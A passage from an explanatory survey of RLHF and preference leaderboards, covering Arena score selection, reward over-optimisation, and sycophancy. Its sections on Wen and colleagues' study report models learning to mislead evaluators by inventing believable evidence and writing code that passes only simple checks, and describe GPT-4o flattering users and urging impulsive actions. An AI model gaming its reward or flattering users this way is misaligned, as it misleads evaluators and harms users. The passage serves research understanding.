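Still, length-controlled win rates match human votes better overall than raw win rates do. According to RainbowPO, their rank correlation with Chatbot Arena is 0.98, compared with 0.93 for raw win rates. But that correlation is across many models, and a small measured gain from one training method may still be wrong. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) trained a model to obey requests for a particular length, and the model's length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29% depending on the length requested. Some of that change may reflect a real difference in quality, since a longer answer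 has room for more content, and the paper argues that many questions have no well-defined right length.

Chatbot Arena applies a similar correction, called style control, to human votes. It adds differences in length and formatting as variables in the Bradley-Terry fit, so that the scores estimate how models would compare if their answers were alike in length and formatting. It has the same weakness, because a heading or a list can make an answer more useful.

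### Llama 4 on the Arena

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised an Arena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version", according to the announcement quoted on software developer Simon Willison's blog. This version was different from the one Meta released to the public. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reported that the experimental version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

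The Arena published more than 2,000 comparisons involving the experimental version, which gave long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The unmodified Maverick ranked below the older models GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro when the Arena scored it, according to a summary of Wiggers in *Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranks below older rival AI models*.

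Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the Arena did not specifically forbid customised versions, and that Meta's entry had "Experimental" in its name. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), the Arena's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They said they were updating their policies to support fair and reproducible evaluation.

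Voters may have genuinely preferred the experimental version, but it was a mistake to treat its score as a measurement of the model that people could download. The emoticons are not proof that style alone produced the high rank, because the two versions may have differed in other ways.

### Publishing the best of many variants

Meta had tested many more versions than this one. Between January and March 2025, Singh and colleagues repeatedly asked anonymous models on the Arena who had made them. They attributed 27 private variants to Meta, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon, and found none from academic labs. Models can misreport who made them, so these counts are approximate. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this.

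Developers could test several variants privately and choose which one to release, without publishing the other scores. Like picking the best of several seeds, this tends to raise the reported score even if every variant comes from the same recipe. If the scores are normally distributed, the best of ten is expected to be 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of twenty 1.87.

How much this matters depends on how widely the scores vary. *The Leaderboard Illusion* says in its summary of findings that testing 10 variants raises the best score by about 100 points in simulation, but its body and appendix give about 50 points for 20 variants. If scores are normally distributed, the first figure requires a standard deviation of about 65 points (100/1.54), and the second about 27.

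That spread comes from luck in the votes, which has a standard deviation of 6.3 points at 3,000 votes, and from true differences between the variants. The two variances add, so luck's share of the best score's lead equals its share of the total variance.

| Variants tested | Expected lead of the best over the average | Standard deviation of scores | Part of the lead due to luck |
|---|---|---|---|
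| 10 identical | 10 points | 6.3 | 10 points |
| 10, as in the summary of findings | 100 points | 65 | 1 point |
| 20, as in the body of the paper | 50 points | 27 | 3 points |

Luck alone produces a modest lead, which shrinks as votes accumulate. A lead of 50 or 100 points would come almost entirely from true differences in how much voters liked the variants, so the selected model would also do better in new Arena votes. But the score would overstate the quality of the method that produced the variants if readers compared the best of twenty from one developer with a single attempt from another.

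The 100-point figure also requires the variants to differ widely in rating. With a standard deviation of 65 points, the best and worst of ten would typically be about 200 points apart, and the best would beat the worst in 76% of comparisons. That gap seems large for final candidates of the same model, though perhaps not for versions with deliberately different styles.

Singh and colleagues also tried this on the live site. They submitted the same small Cohere model twice, and the copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 20 points on each side. If these are the usual 95% intervals, two identical models would differ by about 12 points on average, so a gap of 17 is unremarkable, and chance alone can separate models by a few places on the leaderboard. Two different candidates for a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models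 between them. Their intervals overlap, but the difference is about 2.2 standard errors, so it probably isn't all due to chance. One pair isn't enough to estimate how widely variants usually differ.

LMArena, which operates the leaderboard, contested the paper in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that the numbers in the original plot behind the claim of 100 points or more were "unrelated to Chatbot Arena", and that it was working with the researchers to amend the paper's claims. This may explain why the paper now contains two different figures. LMArena also objected that the paper put open models at 8.8% of the leaderboard, while LMArena's own statistics gave 40.9%. Much of that dispute was about which models count as open. The paper's current text estimates that fully open-source models received 8.9% of the Arena's data and that models with downloadable weights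 but more restrictive licences received another 29.7%, for a total of 38.6%.

In response to the concern about selection, the Arena said it published a score only for the model a provider released, so providers couldn't simply report their highest test score. Willison objected that this missed the point, since a provider could still test dozens of models and release the one that scored best. If the published score uses only votes cast after that choice, a lucky test result doesn't inflate it, but a provider can still benefit from choosing among variants that truly differ. According to The Decoder, the operators also disputed that submitting several variants automatically gives an advantage, and said they were reviewing some of the recommendations in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, such as fairer rules for choosing which models voters see. The paper's abstract for the 2025 NeurIPS conference still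 reports 27 private variants from one provider.

### Whether the boards measure persuasiveness

Developers who test models on the Arena also receive its users' prompts, some of which recur. In Singh and colleagues' sample, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. To estimate how much such data helps, the researchers fine-tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, varying only the share of Arena data in the training mix. They compared each copy with Llama 3.1 8B on 500 prompts from ArenaHard, a test made from Arena questions, with GPT-4o as the judge. The win rate was 23.5% with no Arena data, 42.7% when it made up 30% of the mix, and 49.9% when it made up 70%. The paper reports the largest improvement, 26 percentage points, as a relative gain of 112%.

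On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, the same three models scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%. Singh and colleagues conclude that the Arena gain didn't generalise. But a short round of fine-tuning on conversations wouldn't necessarily improve academic knowledge, even if it made the model a better assistant. Open-ended questions from a different group of users would have been a fairer test.

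Landgrebe and Smith (2026) go further in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, arguing that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are to typical users on typical queries, not performance in sustained tasks with real consequences. This criticism doesn't depend on their wider thesis that artificial general intelligence is mathematically impossible. They offer no new data for the criticism and infer it mainly from *The Leaderboard Illusion*.

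The claim about typical queries is well supported. The Arena limits prompts to 12,000 characters, and Singh and colleagues note that its users are disproportionately software developers. In a published sample of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions mentioned *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer. A high Arena score is therefore weak evidence of how well a model handles long documents or work that takes days.

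The claim about persuasiveness is harder to establish. A voter who asks for a poem or a rewritten email can judge the result directly, and an answer that pleases this voter has largely succeeded. A voter who asks a medical or legal question may be unable to tell a correct answer from a confident but wrong one, and usually votes before finding out. A single score combines both kinds of vote, so you can't tell from it how much of a gain came from each.

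## Higher reward or approval without better answers

RLHF can change three quantities that are easy to confuse. The training reward is the score the reward model gives an answer. Approval is human evaluators' judgment of which of two answers is better, or of whether a single answer is right. Correctness is whether the answer is right by a standard that doesn't depend on convincing anyone. A program can earn a high score from a reward model, look fine to a programmer who has ten minutes to check it, and still fail on unusual inputs.

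The training algorithm optimizes only the training reward. Developers hope that as reward rises, people will approve of the answers more, and that the answers will also be more correct. If reward rises but approval doesn't, people can notice by looking at the answers. They may not be able to tell when approval rises without correctness, so researchers need tasks with known solutions to detect this.

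### Over-optimisation curves

To find out how far a policy can be optimised against a reward model before quality suffers, researchers have to judge its answers repeatedly during optimisation. Human comparisons on that scale are expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a model instead. They treated the scores of the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the truth and called it the "gold" reward model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They set aside a tenth of the pairs for validation and used the rest to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

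They did this with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n sampling. In best-of-n sampling the policy itself doesn't change. It writes n answers to a prompt, and the proxy picks the one it scores highest, so a larger n means harder optimisation. The KL divergence between the selected answers and the policy's ordinary answers follows from n alone:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two simple formulas fitted the gold scores:

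best-of-n sampling: gold score = d · (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d · (a − b·log d)

The starting policy has a gold score of zero, and one unit is one standard deviation of the gold scores. The number a describes how fast the score climbs at first, and b how strongly further optimisation eats into the gain. Both depend on the method and the reward model. With illustrative values of a = 1 and b = 0.25, the best-of-n curve looks like this:

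| d | KL | Answers sampled per prompt (n) | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | about 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | about 150 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 9 | about 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | about 24 million | 0 |

The gold score peaks at d = a/(2b), which is 2 here, and returns to zero at d = a/b, which is 4. The proxy score keeps rising, roughly in proportion to d. Anyone who watched only the proxy would think the answers at d = 4 were the best so far, when they are no better than the starting policy's.

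Best-of-n sampling is unlikely to lose its whole gain in practice, because nobody samples 24 million answers to one prompt. Gao and colleagues' largest run used 60,000 answers, or a d of about 3.2. They had chosen the formula using runs of up to 1,000 answers, so the larger run was a real test of its predictions.

Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because each update starts from the policy the previous one produced. Without a KL penalty, d grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps. The gold score peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Reinforcement learning also used much more KL than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement, so comparing KL between two methods doesn't show which has optimised harder.

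Two kinds of error in the proxy can explain these curves. The first is random noise. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance, then choosing answers with high proxy scores selects equally for quality and lucky noise. A rise of two points in the proxy then brings one point of real improvement. Such noise exaggerates a gain but never reverses it. The gold score falls only if there is a second kind of error, in which the relationship between the two scores changes as the answers move away from those in the comparisons. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the proxy will keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Gao and colleagues expected failures like this to account for most of the decline.

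Larger proxy reward models and more comparisons both gave higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did little better than chance. Larger policies gained less from optimisation, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL. The KL penalty worked like stopping the run early. It didn't improve the gold score at a given KL, although Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on their training settings.

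They also considered the common remedy of pausing now and then to collect fresh comparisons and train a new reward model. If a and b stay the same in every round and the distances add up, splitting a run into k rounds adds b·d·log k to the final gold score. They derived this from the fitted curve and didn't test it.

Because the gold model's labels are correct by definition, the experiment leaves out the errors of human labellers, who may prefer an answer that only appears to do what was asked. Gao and colleagues call this omission the main limitation of their work.

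### What later work added

The 2022 experiments gave no clean rule for how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In a simplified model where the true rewards of possible answers follow a normal distribution, they prove that

gain ≤ σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true rewards, K is the KL divergence allowed to the policy, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The minimum means that the scarcer resource limits the gain. If the policy can move only a little, its gain will be small however good the reward model is. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so in this model they can't help find an answer better than the best of those. The best of N draws from a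 normal distribution improves very slowly with N, roughly as the square root of log N.

To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and increased the data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score and log M explained 99.0%, too small a difference to favour either. Statistical tests on the larger proxies favoured the square root. The pattern persisted when the researchers added enough noise to change about a third of the labels.

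If the rule holds, more data soon brings very little improvement. Equal gains require equal steps in √(log M), so matching the gain from increasing 600 comparisons to 300,000 would take about 1.2 billion comparisons. That is about 4,000 times as many as 300,000, whereas the first gain took a 500-fold increase.

Aouad and colleagues made their datasets larger by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest covered only two prompts and the largest 1,000. The larger datasets were therefore also more varied, which probably accounts for some of the measured benefit.

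The rule also implies that how far a policy can safely move from its starting point depends on how much data the reward model was trained on. A KL budget that suits a reward model trained on 300,000 comparisons may be too large for one trained on 3,000.

Rafailov and colleagues (2024) found the same rise and fall in DPO and similar methods, which don't use a separate reward model, according to Aouad and colleagues' review of earlier work. Other researchers have reduced over-optimisation by combining several reward models or scoring uncertain answers cautiously. Both the new and old curves come from a model used in place of people, and Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences and actual policy training to future work. The curves therefore don't show where the peak lies for any commercial model.

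### Approval without correctness

If people could always recognise a better answer, a developer could find the peak by having evaluators judge the model's answers at several points during training. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF can also mislead the evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They chose two tasks with known solutions to compare approval with correctness.

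The first task used QuALITY, which has questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens. The model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Wen and colleagues trained one version with a task-specific reward model, built from earlier human judgements of such arguments, and another with a general reward model, built from Chatbot Arena votes. The second task used APPS, which has programming problems with an average of 34 automatic tests each. There were too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests. Wen and colleagues chose this rule because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

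For each task, the researchers drew 250 questions and had people judge answers the model gave before and after reinforcement learning. On QuALITY, 35 evaluators hired through Upwork could consult the passage and had three minutes per question. On APPS, ten students with Python experience could run the programs and had ten minutes per question. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know which version of the model had produced each answer.

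| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| APPS, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

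Correctness hardly improved in any of the three settings. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators were wrong more than half the time. The last column is the false positive rate, which Wen and colleagues calculated only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong. This makes the comparison fair, but the column can't be combined directly with the approval figures, which cover all the questions.

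The 6.0-point rise in approval would be weak evidence alone, since the margin of error on the difference between two independent samples of 250 is almost nine points. The increase in evaluators' errors is stronger evidence. Depending on the setting, between 71% and 90% of evaluators made more mistakes after the training. Paired tests gave p-values of 0.003, 0.003 and 0.049, the last for the programming task, which had ten evaluators. Those ten spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so carelessness doesn't explain their additional mistakes.

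Changes in the model's answers may explain the evaluators' mistakes. Before the training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent, and it invented more believable evidence. Its wrong programs also became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, so evaluators relied on running tests. In one example, the program written after training passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the APPS tests. The program written before training passed 58.3% of the APPS tests but typically failed the evaluator's first test.

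Wen and colleagues also trained models with correctness itself as the reward. Those models became more accurate and misled evaluators far less often when they were wrong. This suggests that the cause is the flawed reward rather than reinforcement learning itself.

The programming result tests RLHF less directly than the paper's title suggests, because no human comparisons entered its reward. The two-test rule agreed with evaluators' verdicts almost as well as evaluators agreed with each other (a correlation of 0.59 against 0.63). But this automatic check covers too little, and training on it rewards a model only for passing simple tests.

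### The re-examination

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll wanted to build on this study and began by rerunning its code. They noticed that their trained models gave the same letter, always A or always B, in about 98% of answers. Their findings appeared in the 2026 blog track of the machine-learning conference ICLR, as *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*

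The code had cut off each story after fewer than 500 tokens. Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full and shortened stories and asked whether the shortened one still contained enough information to answer the question. GPT-4o judged that it did not in 86% to 88% of cases, so the policy could only guess on most questions during training. GPT-4o may have misjudged some cases, but it could do the task, since it picked the correct answer more than 90% of the time when given the full stories.

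The reward model had even less information. During reinforcement learning, it received the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument, but no part of the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it. Because the policy couldn't find the correct answer and the reward model couldn't recognise it, training could improve little besides the persuasiveness of the writing.

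Chandna and colleagues then repaired the setting with the general reward model. They gave the full story to both models, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during the training, whereas in the original it had stayed at about 50%. (The training curve in their appendix runs from 36% to 70%. Either way, the gain is large.)

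They also ran the new model with the shortened stories and gave the reward model no story. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the missing text explains why the original model didn't learn to answer correctly. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, even with the text still missing, so the change of model or the added reasoning must explain part of the difference. This contradicts a line in their summary, which attributes the misleading behaviour in the simulation entirely to the missing text. They lacked the computing budget to test the remaining changes separately, since each run took eight specialised processors about three days.

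The repair covers one of the three settings, and Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether the repaired model's remaining errors would fool evaluators more often than before. They found a milder version of the problem on APPS, but did not retrain that model. The code there cut off roughly a third of the task descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense style that evaluators found hard to read.

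Wen and colleagues replied that they left the information out by design. They argued that real evaluators also have limited time and information, and that the judges in an earlier study of debate between models hadn't seen the whole story. Chandna and colleagues answered that those judges had other ways to check an argument, and that the original paper never mentions the decision to leave the information out. Wen and colleagues' reply also doesn't match their experiment in one respect, because the human evaluators on QuALITY did have the passage, though only for three minutes.

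The original finding that evaluators accepted more wrong answers after the training still stands. But the re-examination undermines the claim that standard RLHF produced this, because a developer would normally give the models the text they have to answer questions about. The original study is better evidence for the narrower claim that training can raise approval without improving correctness when neither the policy nor the reward can track correctness. That condition may hold for real tasks that are too hard for labellers to check, but the experiment can't show how common it is.

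### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for feedback can reward misleading answers, and say that this has already happened in products trained on user feedback. They consider this importantly different from training on paid annotators' judgements. Users rate answers to their own questions, about their own lives, and nobody instructs them to check facts.

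OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025, and began withdrawing it on 28 April. The model had become sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

Before its release, the update generally did well on OpenAI's offline evaluations, which cover areas such as mathematics, coding and chat. In an A/B test, a small share of users received the new model, and their ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage suggested that they liked it. The contrary evidence was informal comments from some expert testers, who said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and it released the update because of the positive signals from users.

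The A/B test could hardly have caught the problem, because its measures included users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had added a new training reward based on those same ratings. If users tend to reward agreement, that tendency raises both the training reward and the test result. The test may have been right that users liked the answers, even if the answers were bad for them.

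The update combined the ratings with changes to how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account published a few days earlier, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Neither account gives figures for how sycophantic the model became or how much each change contributed. They are good evidence that favourable user ratings can accompany a serious fault, but weaker evidence about its cause.

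After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release checks and would be willing to block a launch based on testers' impressions, even when A/B results looked good.

### Sycophancy in preference data

OpenAI's remark about its main reward signal suggests that preference training can reduce sycophancy as well as increase it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when each happens. For prompts in which the user states or implies a false belief, it divides the possible answers into those that agree with the belief and those that correct it.

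Under the policy that maximises the RLHF objective, each answer's probability is proportional to its starting probability times e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward and β is the weight of the KL penalty. Suppose that the starting policy agrees with a false belief 30% of the time, that every agreeing answer scores 0.1 points more than every correcting one, and that β is 0.1. The odds of agreement are multiplied by e, about 2.7, and the policy agrees 54% of the time. If the correcting answers score 0.1 points more, agreement falls from 30% to 14%. A lead of 0.1 points corresponds to raters choosing the agreeing answer in 52.5% of comparisons. A bias too small to notice in a few hundred comparisons can therefore change behaviour substantially if training comes close to its optimum.

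Real rewards vary within each group, so the direction depends on whether agreeing answers are over-represented among those with high rewards. Counting how often raters prefer agreement doesn't show whether they are. Suppose raters prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time in each of nine pairs, but only 1% of the time in a tenth, where the false belief is dangerous. Raters favour agreement in most pairs, but the average log-odds of preferring it is slightly negative, so a reward model that fits these preferences exactly will score corrections higher on average.

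Shapira and colleagues tested whether publicly available reward models favour answers that agree with a user's error. They took factual questions and added a false suggestion from the user, such as a tentative guess at the answer. For each prompt they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with the reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts.

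The researchers then applied best-of-n sampling. As n increased, the selected answers became more sycophantic on prompts where the reward model favoured agreement and less sycophantic on the others. A model trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic overall than the corresponding SFT model, but this comparison is less controlled than the sampling test because it involves finished models. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, also describes sycophancy as varying with the task, the preference data and the training set-up.

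Some of the tendency to agree with users comes from paid raters. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises Sharma and colleagues' analysis of Anthropic's public preference data, in which raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. Shapira and colleagues add that this held after Sharma's team controlled for truthfulness and other qualities. A rater may find agreement more polite, or may share the user's mistake.

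If shared mistakes matter much, the bias should be strongest when people rate answers to their own prompts. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that such ratings produce more sycophantic models than ratings from independent labellers, but they haven't tested this. Paid raters aren't necessarily independent, since those used by Bai and colleagues rated answers to their own prompts, as ChatGPT users do. A fair test would have prompt writers and independent labellers rate the same answers, then train a model on each set of ratings.

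Developers can also correct the reward by subtracting a penalty when an answer endorses a false belief. In the example above, a penalty of 0.1 points would bring agreement back to 30%, the rate of the starting policy. Shapira and colleagues prove that such a penalty prevents the increase in agreement while changing the trained policy as little as possible, and they cite earlier experiments in which penalising agreement reduced sycophancy under best-of-n sampling. However, the method needs an automatic detector of agreement with false beliefs, which is another proxy. If the detector misses implied agreement, training against it may teach the model to imply agreement more often.

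## Comparing RLHF with prompting and simpler training

Critics who call RLHF incremental believe that a pretrained model already has the knowledge it needs, and that a good prompt or a modest set of example answers would bring most of it out. To test this, researchers have to compare the finished model with others that started from the same pretrained model and skipped some of the training, because the finished model's performance alone doesn't show which step produced the gains.

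### Four baselines

| Baseline | What the RLHF model's lead over it measures |
|---|---|
| The pretrained model with a carefully written prompt | The effect of all training after pretraining |
| Supervised fine-tuning on answers as good as the preferred ones | What comparing better and worse answers adds to good examples |
| Best-of-n sampling from the SFT model, with the same reward model | What changing the policy adds to choosing among its answers |
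| DPO on the same comparisons | What a separate reward model and reinforcement learning add |

These comparisons are only informative if the two systems are alike in other respects. Suppose a developer collects new preference data for RLHF, and the answers in it are better than those in the old SFT data. Part of the RLHF model's lead over the old SFT model then comes from the better answers. A fairer SFT baseline would also train on the preferred answers from the new data. A prompted baseline needs similar care, since adding a few worked examples to GPT-3's prompt considerably reduced InstructGPT's lead over it.

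Best-of-n sampling avoids further training of the model but takes more compute in use, because the model has to write n answers every time. If the reward model's scores for a prompt are normally distributed, the best of 16 answers will on average score 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. An RLHF run that raises the average reward by less than this gains less than best-of-16 sampling would, but the trained model needs to write only one answer.

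DPO takes less computing than reinforcement learning because it trains on answers that already exist. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on open models from the Allen Institute for AI, shows that when its largest reasoning model went through reinforcement learning, writing new answers took about five times as much computing as updating the model.

### The case that alignment is superficial

*LIMA* (2023) stated the objection as the superficial alignment hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a model learns its knowledge and abilities almost entirely in pretraining, and alignment (the training that makes it an assistant) teaches it which style and format to use with people. If so, a small number of examples should be enough for alignment. The researchers collected 1,000 varied prompts, with answers that all had the style of a helpful assistant. Some examples came from question-and-answer forums, and the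 researchers wrote the others. They fine-tuned a LLaMA model on these examples and tested it on 300 other prompts. Human evaluators judged its answers as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of cases, according to an expert's summary in *OpenScholar* (2024).

The 43% includes ties, so raters preferred GPT-4's answer in the other 57%. The two systems also had different pretraining. The result shows how well a strong pretrained model can perform after training on 1,000 examples. Finding out what RLHF would add would require applying it to the same LLaMA model and comparing the two versions.

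Lin and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, introduced URIAL, a prompting method that requires no training beyond pretraining. It places a set of instructions and as few as three fixed examples before each question. In tests that used AI judges, URIAL matched or beat some models that had gone through SFT or RLHF. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) objects that studies of this kind show only that superficial methods work to a certain degree, not how much of alignment is superficial.

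Part of the disagreement is about definitions. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) notes that supporters of the hypothesis cite three different findings: a few examples can be enough, a few parameters can be enough, and prompts alone can work. Critics exploit undefined terms such as "knowledge" and "capabilities". The paper instead measures the length of the shortest program that gets a given performance out of a model. By its estimates, strong performance can take a program of megabytes or gigabytes with a pretrained model, but less than a kilobyte after post-training. An ability can therefore be present after pretraining but need far more than a short prompt to bring it out.

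The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) compares GPT-4 before and after RLHF on the multiple-choice parts of exams such as the SAT. The model averaged 73.7% before RLHF and 74.0% after. OpenAI concluded that the model's exam performance came mainly from pretraining. This is good evidence that RLHF added little of the knowledge these exams test. But picking one of several options requires almost nothing that RLHF is meant to teach, such as working out what a user wants or explaining an answer clearly.

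In preference training, the data may matter more than the algorithm. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison and colleagues (2024) varied the data, algorithm and reward model separately. Better preference data improved instruction following and truthfulness by up to 8%. PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the reinforcement learning algorithm behind InstructGPT, beat DPO by up to 2.5% in mathematics and 1.2% in general tasks. Larger reward models added up to 5% in mathematics but little elsewhere. Although these are the largest gains they found rather than averages, they suggest that a developer with a small budget should improve the data before replacing DPO with reinforcement learning.

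### Replies to the objection

The most direct comparisons are the human evaluations of InstructGPT and of Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation models, in which training on feedback clearly beat supervised fine-tuning alone. However, the supervised models learned from people's example answers or summaries, not from the outputs that raters later preferred, so a stronger supervised baseline might have narrowed the gap.

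Another reply is that simple training can copy a good model's style without its substance. Gudibande and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's answers. Crowdworkers rated about 70% of the new models' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But targeted tests showed little or no progress towards ChatGPT on tasks that the training data barely covered. These results make LIMA's 43% less convincing, because raters may have rewarded style there too. They also fit the superficial alignment hypothesis, which predicts that fine-tuning on a modest set of examples will mostly change style.

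Supervised training has since changed much more than style. The SFT stage of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think, which reasons at length before it answers, used about 2.3 million examples with full reasoning traces, more than 2,000 times as many as LIMA. After this stage alone, the model solved 57.6% of the problems in AIME 2025, a competition for strong American high-school students. Preference training therefore has less left to add.

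*Olmo 3* also includes a test similar to the supervised baseline missing from the older studies. The researchers paired answers from a strong model, Qwen3 32B, with answers from a much weaker model with 0.6 billion parameters. Fine-tuning an SFT model further on the strong answers lowered its average over ten benchmarks from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. Both methods used the same strong answers, so the weak answers evidently supplied useful information about what to avoid. The researchers suspect that imitating the strong answers didn't help because the model had already trained on better ones. No person judged these pairs, so the test suggests that learning from comparisons helps but doesn't show that human feedback is necessary.

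### Scores after each stage

Some developers now publish benchmark scores after every stage of training, so readers can see what the preference stage changed. *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes Nvidia models that go through RLHF directly after SFT. Nvidia trained the reward model on 82,000 comparisons, over half of them from two public datasets of annotated answers. The Olmo 3 models use DPO at this stage, with pairs of answers that other models wrote and in some cases judged. Unlike Olmo 3 Think, Olmo 3 Instruct answers without a long chain of reasoning.

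The table shows scores in per cent before and after the preference stage. On the chat tests, which are ArenaHard for Nemotron-Cascade and length-controlled AlpacaEval for Olmo, an AI judge compares answers. IFEval uses a program to check whether answers obey precise instructions, such as a word limit. The mathematics test is AIME 2025, and the code test is LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent programming-contest problems. The two developers used different chat tests and different versions of LiveCodeBench, so changes within a row are more informative than differences between rows.

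| Model and preference stage | Chat | Precise instructions | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Cascade 8B, RLHF | 70.0 → 90.1 | 70.8 → 50.1 | 72.8 → 75.0 | 56.7 → 67.2 |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B, DPO | 43.9 → 50.6 | 77.9 → 75.9 | 57.6 → 62.7 | 67.8 → 75.1 |
| Olmo 3 Instruct 7B, DPO | 21.8 → 43.3 | 81.7 → 82.0 | 7.2 → 20.4 | 20.0 → 18.8 |
| Olmo 3.1 Instruct 32B, DPO | 42.2 → 69.7 | 87.7 → 87.3 | 8.2 → 23.3 | 35.4 → 49.6 |

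Chat scores rose for all four models, by 7 to 28 points. Precise instruction following barely changed in the Instruct models, fell slightly in Olmo 3 Think and dropped by 20.7 points in Nemotron-Cascade. Wang and colleagues partly attribute this drop to the reward model, which gives higher scores to responses with qualities people like, even when those qualities conflict with a strict constraint. They also mention overlap between the RLHF prompts and the prompts in IFEval.

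When the Olmo researchers repeated their evaluations, the scores had a standard deviation of about 1.2 points on AlpacaEval, 0.9 on IFEval and 0.3 on LiveCodeBench. The changes of 0.3 and 0.4 points on IFEval could therefore easily be noise, but the chat gains are far too large for that. These standard deviations don't include the variation between training runs. The researchers also used benchmark results to choose the amount of preference data, which probably makes the small gains look slightly larger than they are.

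Whether preference training looks incremental depends on the kind of model. Olmo 3 Think 7B scored 57.6% on AIME 2025 after SFT and 64.6% after all its training, so critics who call it incremental are largely right about this model. The Instruct model of the same size rose from 7.2% after SFT to 20.4% after DPO and 32.5% after reinforcement learning. Longer answers may account for some of that rise, because the researchers found that AIME scores increase with response length.

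### How the order of stages changes the credit

*Olmo 3* reports the effect of leaving out either DPO or the reinforcement learning that follows it. On AIME 2025, the 7-billion-parameter Think model scored 57.6% after SFT, 62.7% with DPO added, 62.4% with reinforcement learning added, and 64.2% with both. Each method alone added about five points, but using both scored only 1.5 points higher than DPO alone and 1.8 points higher than reinforcement learning alone. A critic could therefore call either method incremental by measuring its gain over a model trained with the other. The figures come from a single run, so the exact split is uncertain.

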